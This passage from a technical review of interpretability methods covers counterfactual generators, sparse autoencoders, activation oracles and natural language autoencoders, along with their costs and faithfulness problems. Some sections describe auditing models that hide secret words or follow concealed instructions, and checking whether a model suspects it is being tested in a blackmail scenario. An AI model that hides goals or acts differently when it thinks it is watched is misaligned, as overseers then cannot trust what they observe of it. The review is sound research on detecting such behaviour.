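A generator can also make a model look robust by finding a large edit when a small one would do. When Ross and colleagues replaced their trained version of T5 with the ordinary one, MiCE still flipped 99.5% of the film reviews, but the average edit grew from 17% of the review to 36%. Judged by edit size, the same classifier would look about twice as robust. Even the trained version finds only some of the possible edits. On 76 reviews that people had also edited to flip the prediction, MiCE changed only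 about 30% of the words that the people had changed. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that searching takes too much computation for them to guarantee that no part of an edit would have flipped the prediction by itself.

The range of changes Polyjuice can make depends on the sentence pairs it was trained on. Wu and colleagues warn that their types of change are not exhaustive and that the generator favours some words, with negative words slightly more likely in some contexts. Some of the pairs came from people who rewrote sentences by hand, and *AutoCAD* (2022) notes that such rewrites can lack variety and introduce misleading patterns. *TIGTEC* (2023) considers the approach hard to generalise because many tasks have no sentence pairs to train on.

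### Reasons learned from people

CAGE (Commonsense Auto-Generated Explanations) writes a reason for a prediction instead of an edit. In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) paid crowdworkers to explain the answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions, then trained the language model GPT to write similar explanations. They asked each worker "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?", but the answer shown was the correct one from the dataset, so the workers were not explaining a model's decisions.

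The main version of CAGE writes the explanation first and passes it to a second model, which uses it to choose an answer. This raised accuracy on the development questions from 63.8% to 72.6%. The post-hoc version, which Rajani and colleagues call rationalization, receives the question and the answer and continues a sentence from the word "because". For the positive review of the year's best comedy, Madsen and colleagues give the hypothetical explanation "unpredictable comedies are funny".

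They object that a generator trained this way learns how people think, and learns nothing about how the target model works. The replacement test makes the objection precise if we replace the target model this time. The post-hoc version of CAGE sees only the input and the predicted label, so two classifiers that call the same review positive for entirely different reasons get the same explanation, apart from randomness in the generator. In the case of "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", CAGE couldn't distinguish a classifier misled by *handsome* from one that had learned to like suspense dramas. (An activation verbaliser at least receives something from inside the target.)

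The label may have little effect on the text. Rajani and colleagues found that explanations generated with and without access to the answer were often identical or nearly identical. People who saw only the explanation guessed the model's answer 42% of the time with either version. With explanations written by people, they guessed the answer only 52% of the time.

One reply is that we can test an explanation without knowing how the generator produced it. If the text says something true and useful about the target, it should help an observer predict the target's output. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, trained a language model to act as the observer. An explanation can pass such a test too easily by simply stating the answer, so they divided the examples into those where the observer could predict the output from the explanation alone (leaking) and those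 where it couldn't. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the observer is right about example $i$ when it has both the input and the explanation, and 0 otherwise. Let $b_i$ be the same with the input alone. The score is

$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i\ \text{leaking}} (a_i - b_i) + \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i\ \text{not leaking}} (a_i - b_i)\right],$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the sizes of the two groups. The equal weights matter because about 85% of the human explanations in Rajani and colleagues' dataset leaked the answer, and a simple average would mostly measure those.

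On that dataset, human explanations scored 14.7 percentage points and a rebuilt version of CAGE's main design scored 3.8. A variant that wrote a separate explanation for each possible answer scored 10.3. On a second task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the CAGE design scored 0.6, too close to zero to count as an improvement. The scores did not correlate with BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human explanations that researchers had often used to evaluate such systems. Crowdworkers' ratings could not replace the scores either, because the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer.

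These scores don't settle the objection to post-hoc explanations. In the designs that Hase and colleagues tested, the model that chose the answer either took the explanation as input or generated it too. A separate generator that is given only the input and the label has no other information about the target. If its text helps an observer who already has the input, it must be revealing the label or interpreting the input better than the observer can. The leakage adjustment removes only part of this effect, because a hint that reveals the answer only when combined with the question still counts as help.

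Predicting what the target does on other inputs is a harder test. If the classifier rated the comedy review positive because of the word "unpredictable", replacing it with "predictable" should lower the probability of a positive review, which anyone can check. Wu and colleagues used this kind of test with 13 graduate students, who studied SHAP explanations of a model that detects duplicate questions and then predicted its output on edited questions. On Polyjuice's surprising edits, the students were wrong 45% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. Wu and colleagues had chosen those edits because they contradicted SHAP, so the result is weak evidence about SHAP in general. A fair test would need a representative set of edits, and whoever writes them faces the same problem of coverage.

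### Language models that edit their own inputs

A large language model can write a counterfactual for its own prediction, so no extra model is needed. This might also seem to answer the objection to CAGE, since the same model makes the decision and writes the explanation.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tested language models by asking them to edit an input so that their own prediction would change, then checking whether it did. On a dataset about people's income, the edits changed the prediction 97% of the time on average. When the instructions asked for the smallest possible change, the average fell to 36%, with large differences between models. Across all models and datasets, only 15% of the edits matched the smallest one that would have worked. OpenAI's o3 changed its prediction in about 40% of cases, though its successful edits were close to the smallest possible.

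The 97% overstates how useful the edits are, because an edit that changes almost everything about a person will usually change the prediction but reveal little about what mattered. Smaller edits would be more useful if they were right, but the failure rate suggests they often aren't. For example, a model might say that one more year of education would have changed its answer when it wouldn't have. Models have improved a lot since o3, but the study found no clear relationship between general ability and success at this task, and extra reasoning didn't seem to help.

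A program can catch the invalid edits by running each one through the model again, which takes one more query per edit. MiCE does this hundreds of times for each explanation. Checking one edit doesn't show whether a smaller one exists, so finding small edits still requires a search.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) evaluates ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on sentiment and inference tasks, and counts an edit as faithful if it flips the model's own prediction. Replacing a whole review with its opposite would therefore count as faithful, so the result means little without the study's separate measure of how close the edit stays to the original. To test plausibility, the study also measures how much the edits overlap with words that people marked as reasons.

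## Sparse autoencoders trained on a model's activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an extra model that rewrites the target model's activations as combinations of a few directions that people may be able to name. Every explanation is then expressed in terms of the directions the SAE has learned. Most of the methods in the previous section instead query the target model and work with text.

### How an autoencoder splits an activation

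The method relies on the *superposition hypothesis*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions by giving each concept a direction and using only a few at a time. If so, an activation $x$ with $n$ entries is roughly a sum of a few concept directions.

An SAE looks for those directions with an encoder and a decoder, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write as

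$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The code $f(x)$ has many more than $n$ entries, but most of them are zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space, and the columns together form the dictionary. Researchers call the dictionary entries *features*. If entry 512 of the code is 3.1, the reconstruction $\hat x$ includes 3.1 times column 512. Training minimises

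$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0,$$

where the first term measures the reconstruction error and the second counts the non-zero entries in the code. A larger $\lambda$ gives shorter explanations and worse reconstructions. Some versions enforce sparsity through $\sigma$ instead: a TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero.

This training doesn't assign meanings to features. Researchers usually collect the passages where a feature is most active and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. They then test whether a language model can use the description to predict which other passages activate the feature. An SAE explanation therefore usually depends on two extra models. In "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", for example, a feature described as "disappointment" might be active at *unfulfilling*.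 Researchers would still have to switch the feature off and run the classifier again to find out whether it affected the prediction.

A *transcoder* has the same structure as an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input. Each layer of a language model contains a small network called an MLP, and the transcoder learns to imitate it by minimising $\lVert y_{\text{MLP}}(x) - \hat y(f(x)) \rVert_2^2$ with a sparse code. Its features describe a step in the computation rather than the contents of an activation, as an SAE's do. This helps researchers trace how features in one layer produce features in another, because the direct connections between transcoder features are linear if the attention weights are held fixed. McDougall and colleagues also add a linear shortcut from input to output so that the features don't have to represent the parts of the MLP that are already linear, which made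 the predictions more accurate at the same level of sparsity.

### The error that the features leave out

The reconstruction is never exact, so the full activation is

$$x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j + \varepsilon,$$

where $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $\varepsilon$ is the error. An explanation in terms of features describes the reconstruction and says nothing about $\varepsilon$. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, that explained 85% of the variance in the activations with about 160 features active at a time. The other 15% was in the error.

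A small reconstruction error can still make the target model's predictions much worse. A more direct measure is to replace the real activation with the reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and measure how much worse its predictions get. McDougall and colleagues used both measures on SAEs for different parts of Gemma 3. The share of unexplained variance was about the same for every part, but the damage to predictions was consistently larger for the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They also trained some SAEs for a short extra period to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations.

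The same substitution can test a single explanation. If the film-review classifier gives a very different probability when it runs on the reconstruction, the active features can't fully explain the original prediction.

### What Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 required

The resources needed to train SAEs are best documented for two collections that Google DeepMind trained on its own models and released publicly. The first, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), covers Gemma 2. It has more than 400 SAEs in its main release, or over 2,000 counting versions with different levels of sparsity. Training them used over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

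Lieberum and colleagues trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. For the 9-billion-parameter model, activations from one location in one layer took up about 100 tebibytes for 8 billion tokens, or roughly 14 kilobytes per token. They estimate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than running the target model again to regenerate them once. Regenerating them becomes more attractive if disk space is limited or if the researchers know all the training settings in advance.

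Training a single SAE is much more manageable. With a dictionary of 131,000 features, Lieberum and colleagues could process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about a day. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on 500 million tokens in about 12 hours on one GPU. Most of the resources needed for a collection like Gemma Scope go toward covering every layer, several locations in each layer, and several dictionary sizes.

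Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that it stored about 110 petabytes of data, nearly five times as much as for the first collection, and trained over 1 trillion parameters. The collection also includes some models that span several layers, which are harder to train because the decoder may connect every pair of layers, so the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues reduced the work by starting from SAEs already trained on single layers.

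Anyone who wants to explain Gemma 3 can download these SAEs, but explaining a different model requires training new ones.

### Dictionaries from different random seeds

Explaining a model in terms of SAE features assumes that the model determines the SAE's dictionary. Paulo and Belrose tested this on Llama 3 8B, and Gerasimov and colleagues on GPT-2, by training SAEs that differed only in their random starting point. The resulting dictionaries differed, and how much this matters depends largely on which features fail to recur.

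Gerasimov and colleagues count a feature as recurring in another SAE if that SAE has a feature pointing in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). They call a feature *stable* if it recurs in at least 95% of the other SAEs and *unstable* if it recurs in at most 5%. In their main setting, 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable.

To compare the two groups, they deleted features from the codes and measured the damage to the reconstructions and to GPT-2's predictions. Because stable features were active on more tokens (0.44% on average, against 0.18% for unstable ones), they deleted four unstable features for every stable one. Deleting the stable features still did far more damage. The features' descriptions also differed. "Substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions for unstable features and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively.

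As a group, the unstable features still span much the same region, so the SAEs may be dividing it up in different ways. If several related concepts lie in one plane, many pairs of directions can describe every point in it, so SAEs trained from different starting points can learn different pairs. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Those 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 recurred almost every time. The mechanism can therefore produce instability, though it may not account for every unstable feature in a real model.

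A user can't tell from a single SAE which of its features are stable. More training reduces the share of unstable features, but that share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. An older design had only 0.3% unstable features, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK autoencoder with a similar number of active features. A third option is to train several SAEs, pool the features that recur, and build a new SAE from them. This gave stable features with almost no loss of accuracy, but training all the original SAEs multiplies the computation needed for set-up.

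### Same dictionary, different codes

Even if every training run learned the same dictionary, the explanations could differ, because the encoder also chooses which features to use. For example, if four feature directions are spaced evenly around a cone, the two opposite pairs have the same sum, so an activation equal to that sum has two equally accurate descriptions with no feature in common. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove more generally that for some dictionaries, every encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the activations just as accurately but uses different features for some inputs.

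They also give conditions that rule this out. The main one is that features which appear together must be close to perpendicular. For a dictionary $D$ and any code $z$ that uses only such features, this means

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

with a small $\delta$. If the data are also varied enough and the reconstruction error is small, two SAEs must learn nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and signs of the features.

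Real SAEs fall well short of this. When Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on the small language model Pythia-160M, the matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81. But of the features active in either SAE on a given input, only 40% were shared. Someone who used both SAEs to explain one prediction would get two rather different lists of features, even though the dictionaries looked similar.

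Allowing features to have negative values raised the overlap to 63%, because the dictionary no longer needed separate entries for opposite directions. Adding a penalty for features that were not perpendicular, as the theory recommends, then lowered the overlap to 53%. The theorem guarantees matching codes only as the reconstruction error approaches zero, and the error of these SAEs was not close to zero.

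Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, blame part of the inconsistency on the encoder, which has to produce a good code in a single step. They remove it and instead search for the best code for each activation separately, using

$$\min_{a \ge 0}\ \tfrac12\lVert x - W_{\text{dec}}\,a - b_{\text{dec}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert a\rVert_1,$$

where $a$ is the code. Across two vision and two language models, this made dictionaries 17.6% more consistent between seeds and codes 35.9% more consistent than the average of six kinds of SAE. The gains over the best competitor on each measure were smaller, at 1.9% and 13.3%. The search makes training more expensive, and Choi and colleagues tested it only on small models.

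Agreement between SAE training runs is necessary but not sufficient for the dictionary to match the concepts the target model uses, because two SAEs could agree on a dictionary that doesn't.

### High scores without learned structure

Since nobody knows the true concepts inside a language model, researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores, such as how well they reconstruct activations. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example of how good reconstruction can mislead. Three concepts have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 in a model with only two dimensions. The first concept has its own dimension, while the second and third point in opposite directions along the other, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). An SAE with the right dictionary produces the code (0.5, 0.2, 0). This code reconstructs the activation perfectly, but it makes the first concept look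 strongest and misses the third. If only one of the opposed concepts had been present, the code would have been correct. Cui and colleagues prove that, in their setting, an SAE generally recovers the true concepts only if they are so rare that they almost never occur together.

Korznikov and colleagues tested larger SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 directions were active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, four kinds of SAE each explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, and nearly all the directions they recovered were among the most common.

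These figures depend a lot on the artificial data. Choi and colleagues found that ordinary SAEs recovered most directions when there were only four times as many directions as dimensions and the frequencies were fairly even. Recovery fell sharply with more directions or less even frequencies. It's unclear which of these settings most resembles a real language model.

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions that they partly fixed at random values. One version had random dictionary directions and could train only the encoder, while another had a random encoder. A third could adjust its dictionary, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Their headline comparison is:

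| Test | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of the best single feature at detecting a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at editing one fact while preserving others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random SAEs look nearly as good, but the 0.79 comes from the version that allows limited adjustment, and the limit is loose. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to a random vector can still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to a learned one, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. With the dictionary or the encoder completely fixed, the explained variance fell to about 0.6. Editing scores with a fixed dictionary fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Learning therefore clearly improved these two scores. It made less difference to concept detection, where an SAE with a completely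 random dictionary matched the trained one at 0.70 in one setting. With tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of the same models with random weights. For each SAE, a language model described 100 features and was scored on how well it could use the descriptions to identify where each feature was active. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random models. The gap was visible in the smallest models but narrowed in the larger ones.

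For example, one feature from an untrained model was active on the word "papers", and the generated description associated it with documents such as academic papers and court filings. The examples that activated it most strongly also included abrasive papers, so the feature seems to have followed the word regardless of its meaning. A network with random weights still carries information about which word it received, and a feature that tracks one word is easy to describe, so the description gets a good score even though the network has learned nothing.

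Heap and colleagues point out that an average score can hide real differences between features, and they don't conclude that SAE features are meaningless. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these broad features still had accurate descriptions. Features in random models mostly responded to one word or a few. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism of the tests and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

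This defence seems right, but it means a high average can't support a claim about any one feature. Stability between seeds is a useful extra check. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, although the features could still get high description scores.

### The training text and chat models

An SAE can learn a feature for a concept only if the concept occurs often enough in its training text. In 500 million tokens, a concept that occurs once per 100 million appears about five times, so representing it barely reduces the average error. Korznikov and colleagues found the same bias towards common concepts using artificial data. An SAE may therefore lack a feature for a dangerous but rare behaviour because its training text contained too few examples, even if the target model represents the behaviour clearly.

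Developers have an advantage in training SAEs because they know what their models were trained on. McDougall and colleagues, for example, drew text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining data. Outside researchers normally use public collections such as OpenWebText or FineWeb, so for them an SAE may need an extra dataset as well as an extra model. In *FaithfulSAE* (2025), Cho and colleagues argued that such text can be partly unfamiliar to the target model. They reported that SAEs trained on text generated by the target model itself were more consistent between seeds.

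Developers make a chat model by training a *base* model to continue text, then training it further to follow instructions and hold conversations. An SAE trained on the base model may miss whatever the second stage adds. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from two public datasets, had the chat models answer them, and continued training the base SAEs on the resulting conversations. They cite *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models*, by Kissane and colleagues, as evidence that few features need replacing.

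Starting from the base SAE takes less training and makes it easy to compare features before and after chat training. But the resulting SAE still covers only the kinds of conversation in those two datasets. McDougall and colleagues ran most of their evaluations on text like the SAEs' own training text, so the scores don't show how well the features work on unusual inputs.

### SAE features and plain probes

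Someone who knows which concept to look for and has labelled examples of it may not need an SAE, because they can train a probe to read the concept directly from the activations. A probe can use the whole activation, including the part that an SAE fails to reconstruct. A fair test of SAE features for detecting a known concept therefore has to compare them with a probe trained on the raw activations with the same labels.

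Many published scores compare SAEs only with each other. Choi and colleagues used 113 yes-or-no tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled in 2025, and picked the features that best separated the two answers in each task. For a TopK SAE on GPT-2, the best single feature scored 0.75 and the best five together scored 0.80, where guessing scores 0.5. These figures show that a few features carry useful information about many concepts, but not whether a plain probe would do better. Korznikov and colleagues cite Kantamneni and colleagues' own study as evidence that SAEs generalise poorly across tasks. Random dictionaries also did nearly as well as trained SAEs at detecting concepts with one feature, so even a good score may depend little on what the SAE learned.

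SAEs have a clearer advantage when researchers don't know what to look for, since training them needs no labels and their features may suggest concepts that nobody had thought to test. A researcher could then collect labelled examples of a suggested concept and check it with a probe. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the Google DeepMind team that built the collection says it has given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority but hopes others will find the tools useful. McDougall and colleagues suggest open problems that include comparing SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks.

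## Language models trained to describe activations

SAE features need names before people can interpret them. An activation verbaliser avoids this step by taking an activation as part of its input and describing it in ordinary English. But the description can also reflect the verbaliser's own knowledge and tendencies, so it is hard to tell how much of it comes from the activation.

### Activation oracles

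Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of several language models to answer questions about the original models' activations. Each training example consists of some activations, a question and the right answer. For instance, the target model reads a favourable film review, the question asks whether the sentiment is positive, and the answer is yes. The oracle never receives the review. It receives only the activations, which enter at placeholder tokens in its prompt. If $h_i$ is the oracle's own activation at placeholder $i$ in an early layer and $v_i$ is an activation from the target, the oracle continues its computation with

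$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}.$$

This adds the direction of the target's activation, scaled to the length of the oracle's own.

Some of the questions ask about conversations in which hidden instructions give the assistant a personality, such as a pirate's. Others are yes-or-no questions made from seven existing classification datasets. The rest of the examples need no labels, because the oracle only has to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations in ordinary text. There are about a million examples in total. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion. Madsen and colleagues' scheme would mark an oracle as needing both a supplementary model and a supplementary dataset.

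Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on target models with hidden knowledge, including 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle had never received activations from a fine-tuned model, but it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On a task where the target follows encoded instructions without revealing them, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%.

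### Answers that don't come from the activation

A verbaliser can also answer correctly without revealing anything about the target. Suppose the target's input contains "the United States" and the verbaliser is asked for the country's currency. The verbaliser could recover the phrase from the activations and then answer from its own general knowledge. Researchers call this *text inversion*.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* compares verbalisers with ordinary models that received only the input text, using six kinds of factual question. With Llama 3.1 8B, both approaches averaged 64%. With Ministral 8B, the text-only approach did better, at 68% against 61%. A good score on such questions therefore doesn't show that a verbaliser extracts anything from the activations beyond the input.

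A better test uses facts that only the target has learned. The same researchers fine-tuned target models on biographies of invented people and asked a verbaliser about them. The verbaliser gave the right country 72% of the time when the countries fitted the people's names, but only 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the countries, so it had mostly been inferring them from the names. The researchers also taught invented facts to the verbaliser but not to the target. A faithful description would have contained none of these facts, but the verbaliser's answers matched them 12–45% of the time, depending on the question. Some answers may have matched by chance because there were few possible answers.

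Karvonen and colleagues' oracles did somewhat better on a similar test with shuffled facts. The oracles for open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with 5% without oracle training, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The secret-word task is also fairly good evidence, because the word never appears in the text the target reads. Oracles can therefore extract some information that only the target has, but they often miss it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists text inversion as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate. It proposes improvements such as better conversational data and activations from several layers at once.

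### Confidence and missed concepts

Karvonen and colleagues didn't train their oracles to express uncertainty, and they warn that the oracles often answer even when their confidence is low. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) looked for a confidence score that would separate right answers from wrong ones. It tested five methods on four oracles with the secret-word task, using 6,000 samples for each combination.

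Asking the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 was useless. One oracle answered 100 on nearly every sample, and another gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. It worked much better to ask the same question 20 times and measure how often the most common answer came up, though this takes 20 generations instead of one.

The best method needs a list of possible answers. Torrielli and colleagues computed the probability that the oracle assigned to each of 20 candidate words and chose the most probable. Accuracy rose from 22–43% with free answers to 53–65%. For every oracle, a random right answer also had a higher probability than a random wrong one at least 92% of the time. With free answers, the oracles had often written generic words such as "secret" or "password", even when the right word was the most probable of the 20. But an auditor looking for an unknown motive can't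 list the candidates in advance, and so can't use this method.

An oracle can also fail to mention a concept that is present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) found that oracles can become worse at reporting a concept that was constantly present in their training, even though a probe could still detect the concept inside the oracle. An oracle not mentioning a concept is therefore weak evidence that the target model doesn't represent it.

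### How a natural language autoencoder works

An oracle has to be trained on questions with known answers, and its user has to know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid both requirements. They train one model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description, using how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original as the training signal. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is thus like an SAE whose code is English text.

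The *verbaliser* is a copy of the target model. Its prompt asks for a description of an activation, and the activation $h$ takes the place of one token's embedding. The verbaliser then writes a description $z$ made up of four or five short passages. The *reconstructor* is another copy of the target, cut off after the layer that $h$ came from. It reads only the description, and a learned linear map turns its final activation into an estimate $\hat h(z)$. Training minimises the average squared error

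$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h(z)\rVert^2.$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the *fraction of variance explained*,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Training from plain copies of the target failed because the verbaliser had never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word and wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages that break off at a random point and lists the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to produce each list from the activation at the end of the passage, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. This step alone gives an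 FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

Reinforcement learning then improves the descriptions. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and descriptions that lead to smaller reconstruction errors get a higher reward. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions by ordinary regression. Because the reward doesn't require readable English, a penalty keeps the verbaliser's style close to what it was after the warm start. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs produced garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

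An NLA needs no labels, but it needs two extra models, plus a third to write the summaries. The third model sees only the text, and its summaries are guesses about what a language model would attend to. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

### The cost of training and using an NLA

For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. It took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100 GPUs each, or 576 GPU-hours, not counting the warm start.

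Each additional explanation takes an unusually large amount of compute for an explanation method. Describing one activation takes about 500 output tokens, so describing the activation at every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts.

Describing only a sample of tokens saves computation. To check whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described 50 random tokens from each transcript, which takes about 25,000 output tokens. But sampling can miss things. In a test where the model has the chance to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions mentioned suspicion less often than the model's written output did. The passages that expressed suspicion were a small part of a long response, and even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention suspicion.

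Another option is to average the activations over a window and describe the average. With windows of 64 tokens, the same 10,000-token transcript would need 157 descriptions, or about 80,000 output tokens. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. Averaging made it harder to find a secret word, which showed up mainly at the start of a response. But it helped detect that the model was inventing facts, as long as the window was no longer than the invented passage.

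One NLA may also work for several versions of a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report good transfer between fine-tuned versions, though they did not study it carefully. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used NLAs to describe the difference between the activations of an original model and a fine-tuned copy. The descriptions revealed the copy's secret word in most cases.

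### From reconstruction to faithfulness

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't claim that a good reconstruction proves a description faithful. But anyone who trusts a description because of its reconstruction score needs an argument like this:

1. The reconstructor receives only the description, so anything it recovers about a particular activation must have come from the description.
2. It recovers a lot, since the FVE is 0.6 to 0.8.
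3. The description carries this information through its ordinary meaning.
4. Therefore, what the description says is true of the activation.
5. What is true of the activation helps explain the target model's output.

The first two steps are fairly safe, and there is some evidence for the third. A verbaliser and reconstructor trained together could develop a private code, in which certain phrases don't have their usual meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor doesn't seem to depend on the exact wording.

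*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) did find private codes in small models trained on artificial stories whose facts were all known. In all five standard training runs, the reconstructor came to depend on some false statements. When Dingeto swapped in a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbaliser, the share of these statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their effect. Applying the replacement test to the reconstructor in this way would be a sensible check on larger NLAs.

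The fourth step is the weakest. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to pick out the activation, which a false description can also do. Someone sent to a station to meet "the tall German" may find the right man even if he is Austrian. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' examples, the description for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. The name was wrong but could still help the reconstructor find the right region of activation space.

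To measure how much individual claims matter in a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims to false alternatives, one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true share is probably higher, because the test isn't very sensitive. A related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, paraphrasing did little harm to the reconstruction, while masking the content words made it much worse, which suggests that it depends much more on the general topic than on specific facts.

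Probes also recovered specific facts from these activations much less accurately than the general topic, so many details may be missing from the activations. The warm-start summaries often quote details from the text, so a verbaliser trained to imitate them may keep supplying details even when the activation doesn't contain any.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues support the fifth step with evidence from interventions. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, the NLA's description suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The new line ended in "mouse" or a similar rhyme about half the time. In another case, the prompt indicated that the model would be rewarded for even numbers,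 but the user asked for an odd one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made the model choose odd numbers more often.

Šekrst and Geld accept that these results show a causal link, but point out that the added vector carries the content of the edit. The model may respond to it as it would to a new instruction, so the experiment doesn't show that the original activation encoded a belief about rewards. That objection seems right, because the experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn text into vectors that change behaviour, not that the verbaliser described the original activation correctly.

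### Confabulation in released NLAs

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured the usefulness and accuracy of descriptions from four released NLAs. To measure usefulness, they gave a language model only the description and asked it to choose the text's real continuation from ten candidates. To measure accuracy, they had the same model split each description into separate claims and compare them with the original text.

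| Target model | Right continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
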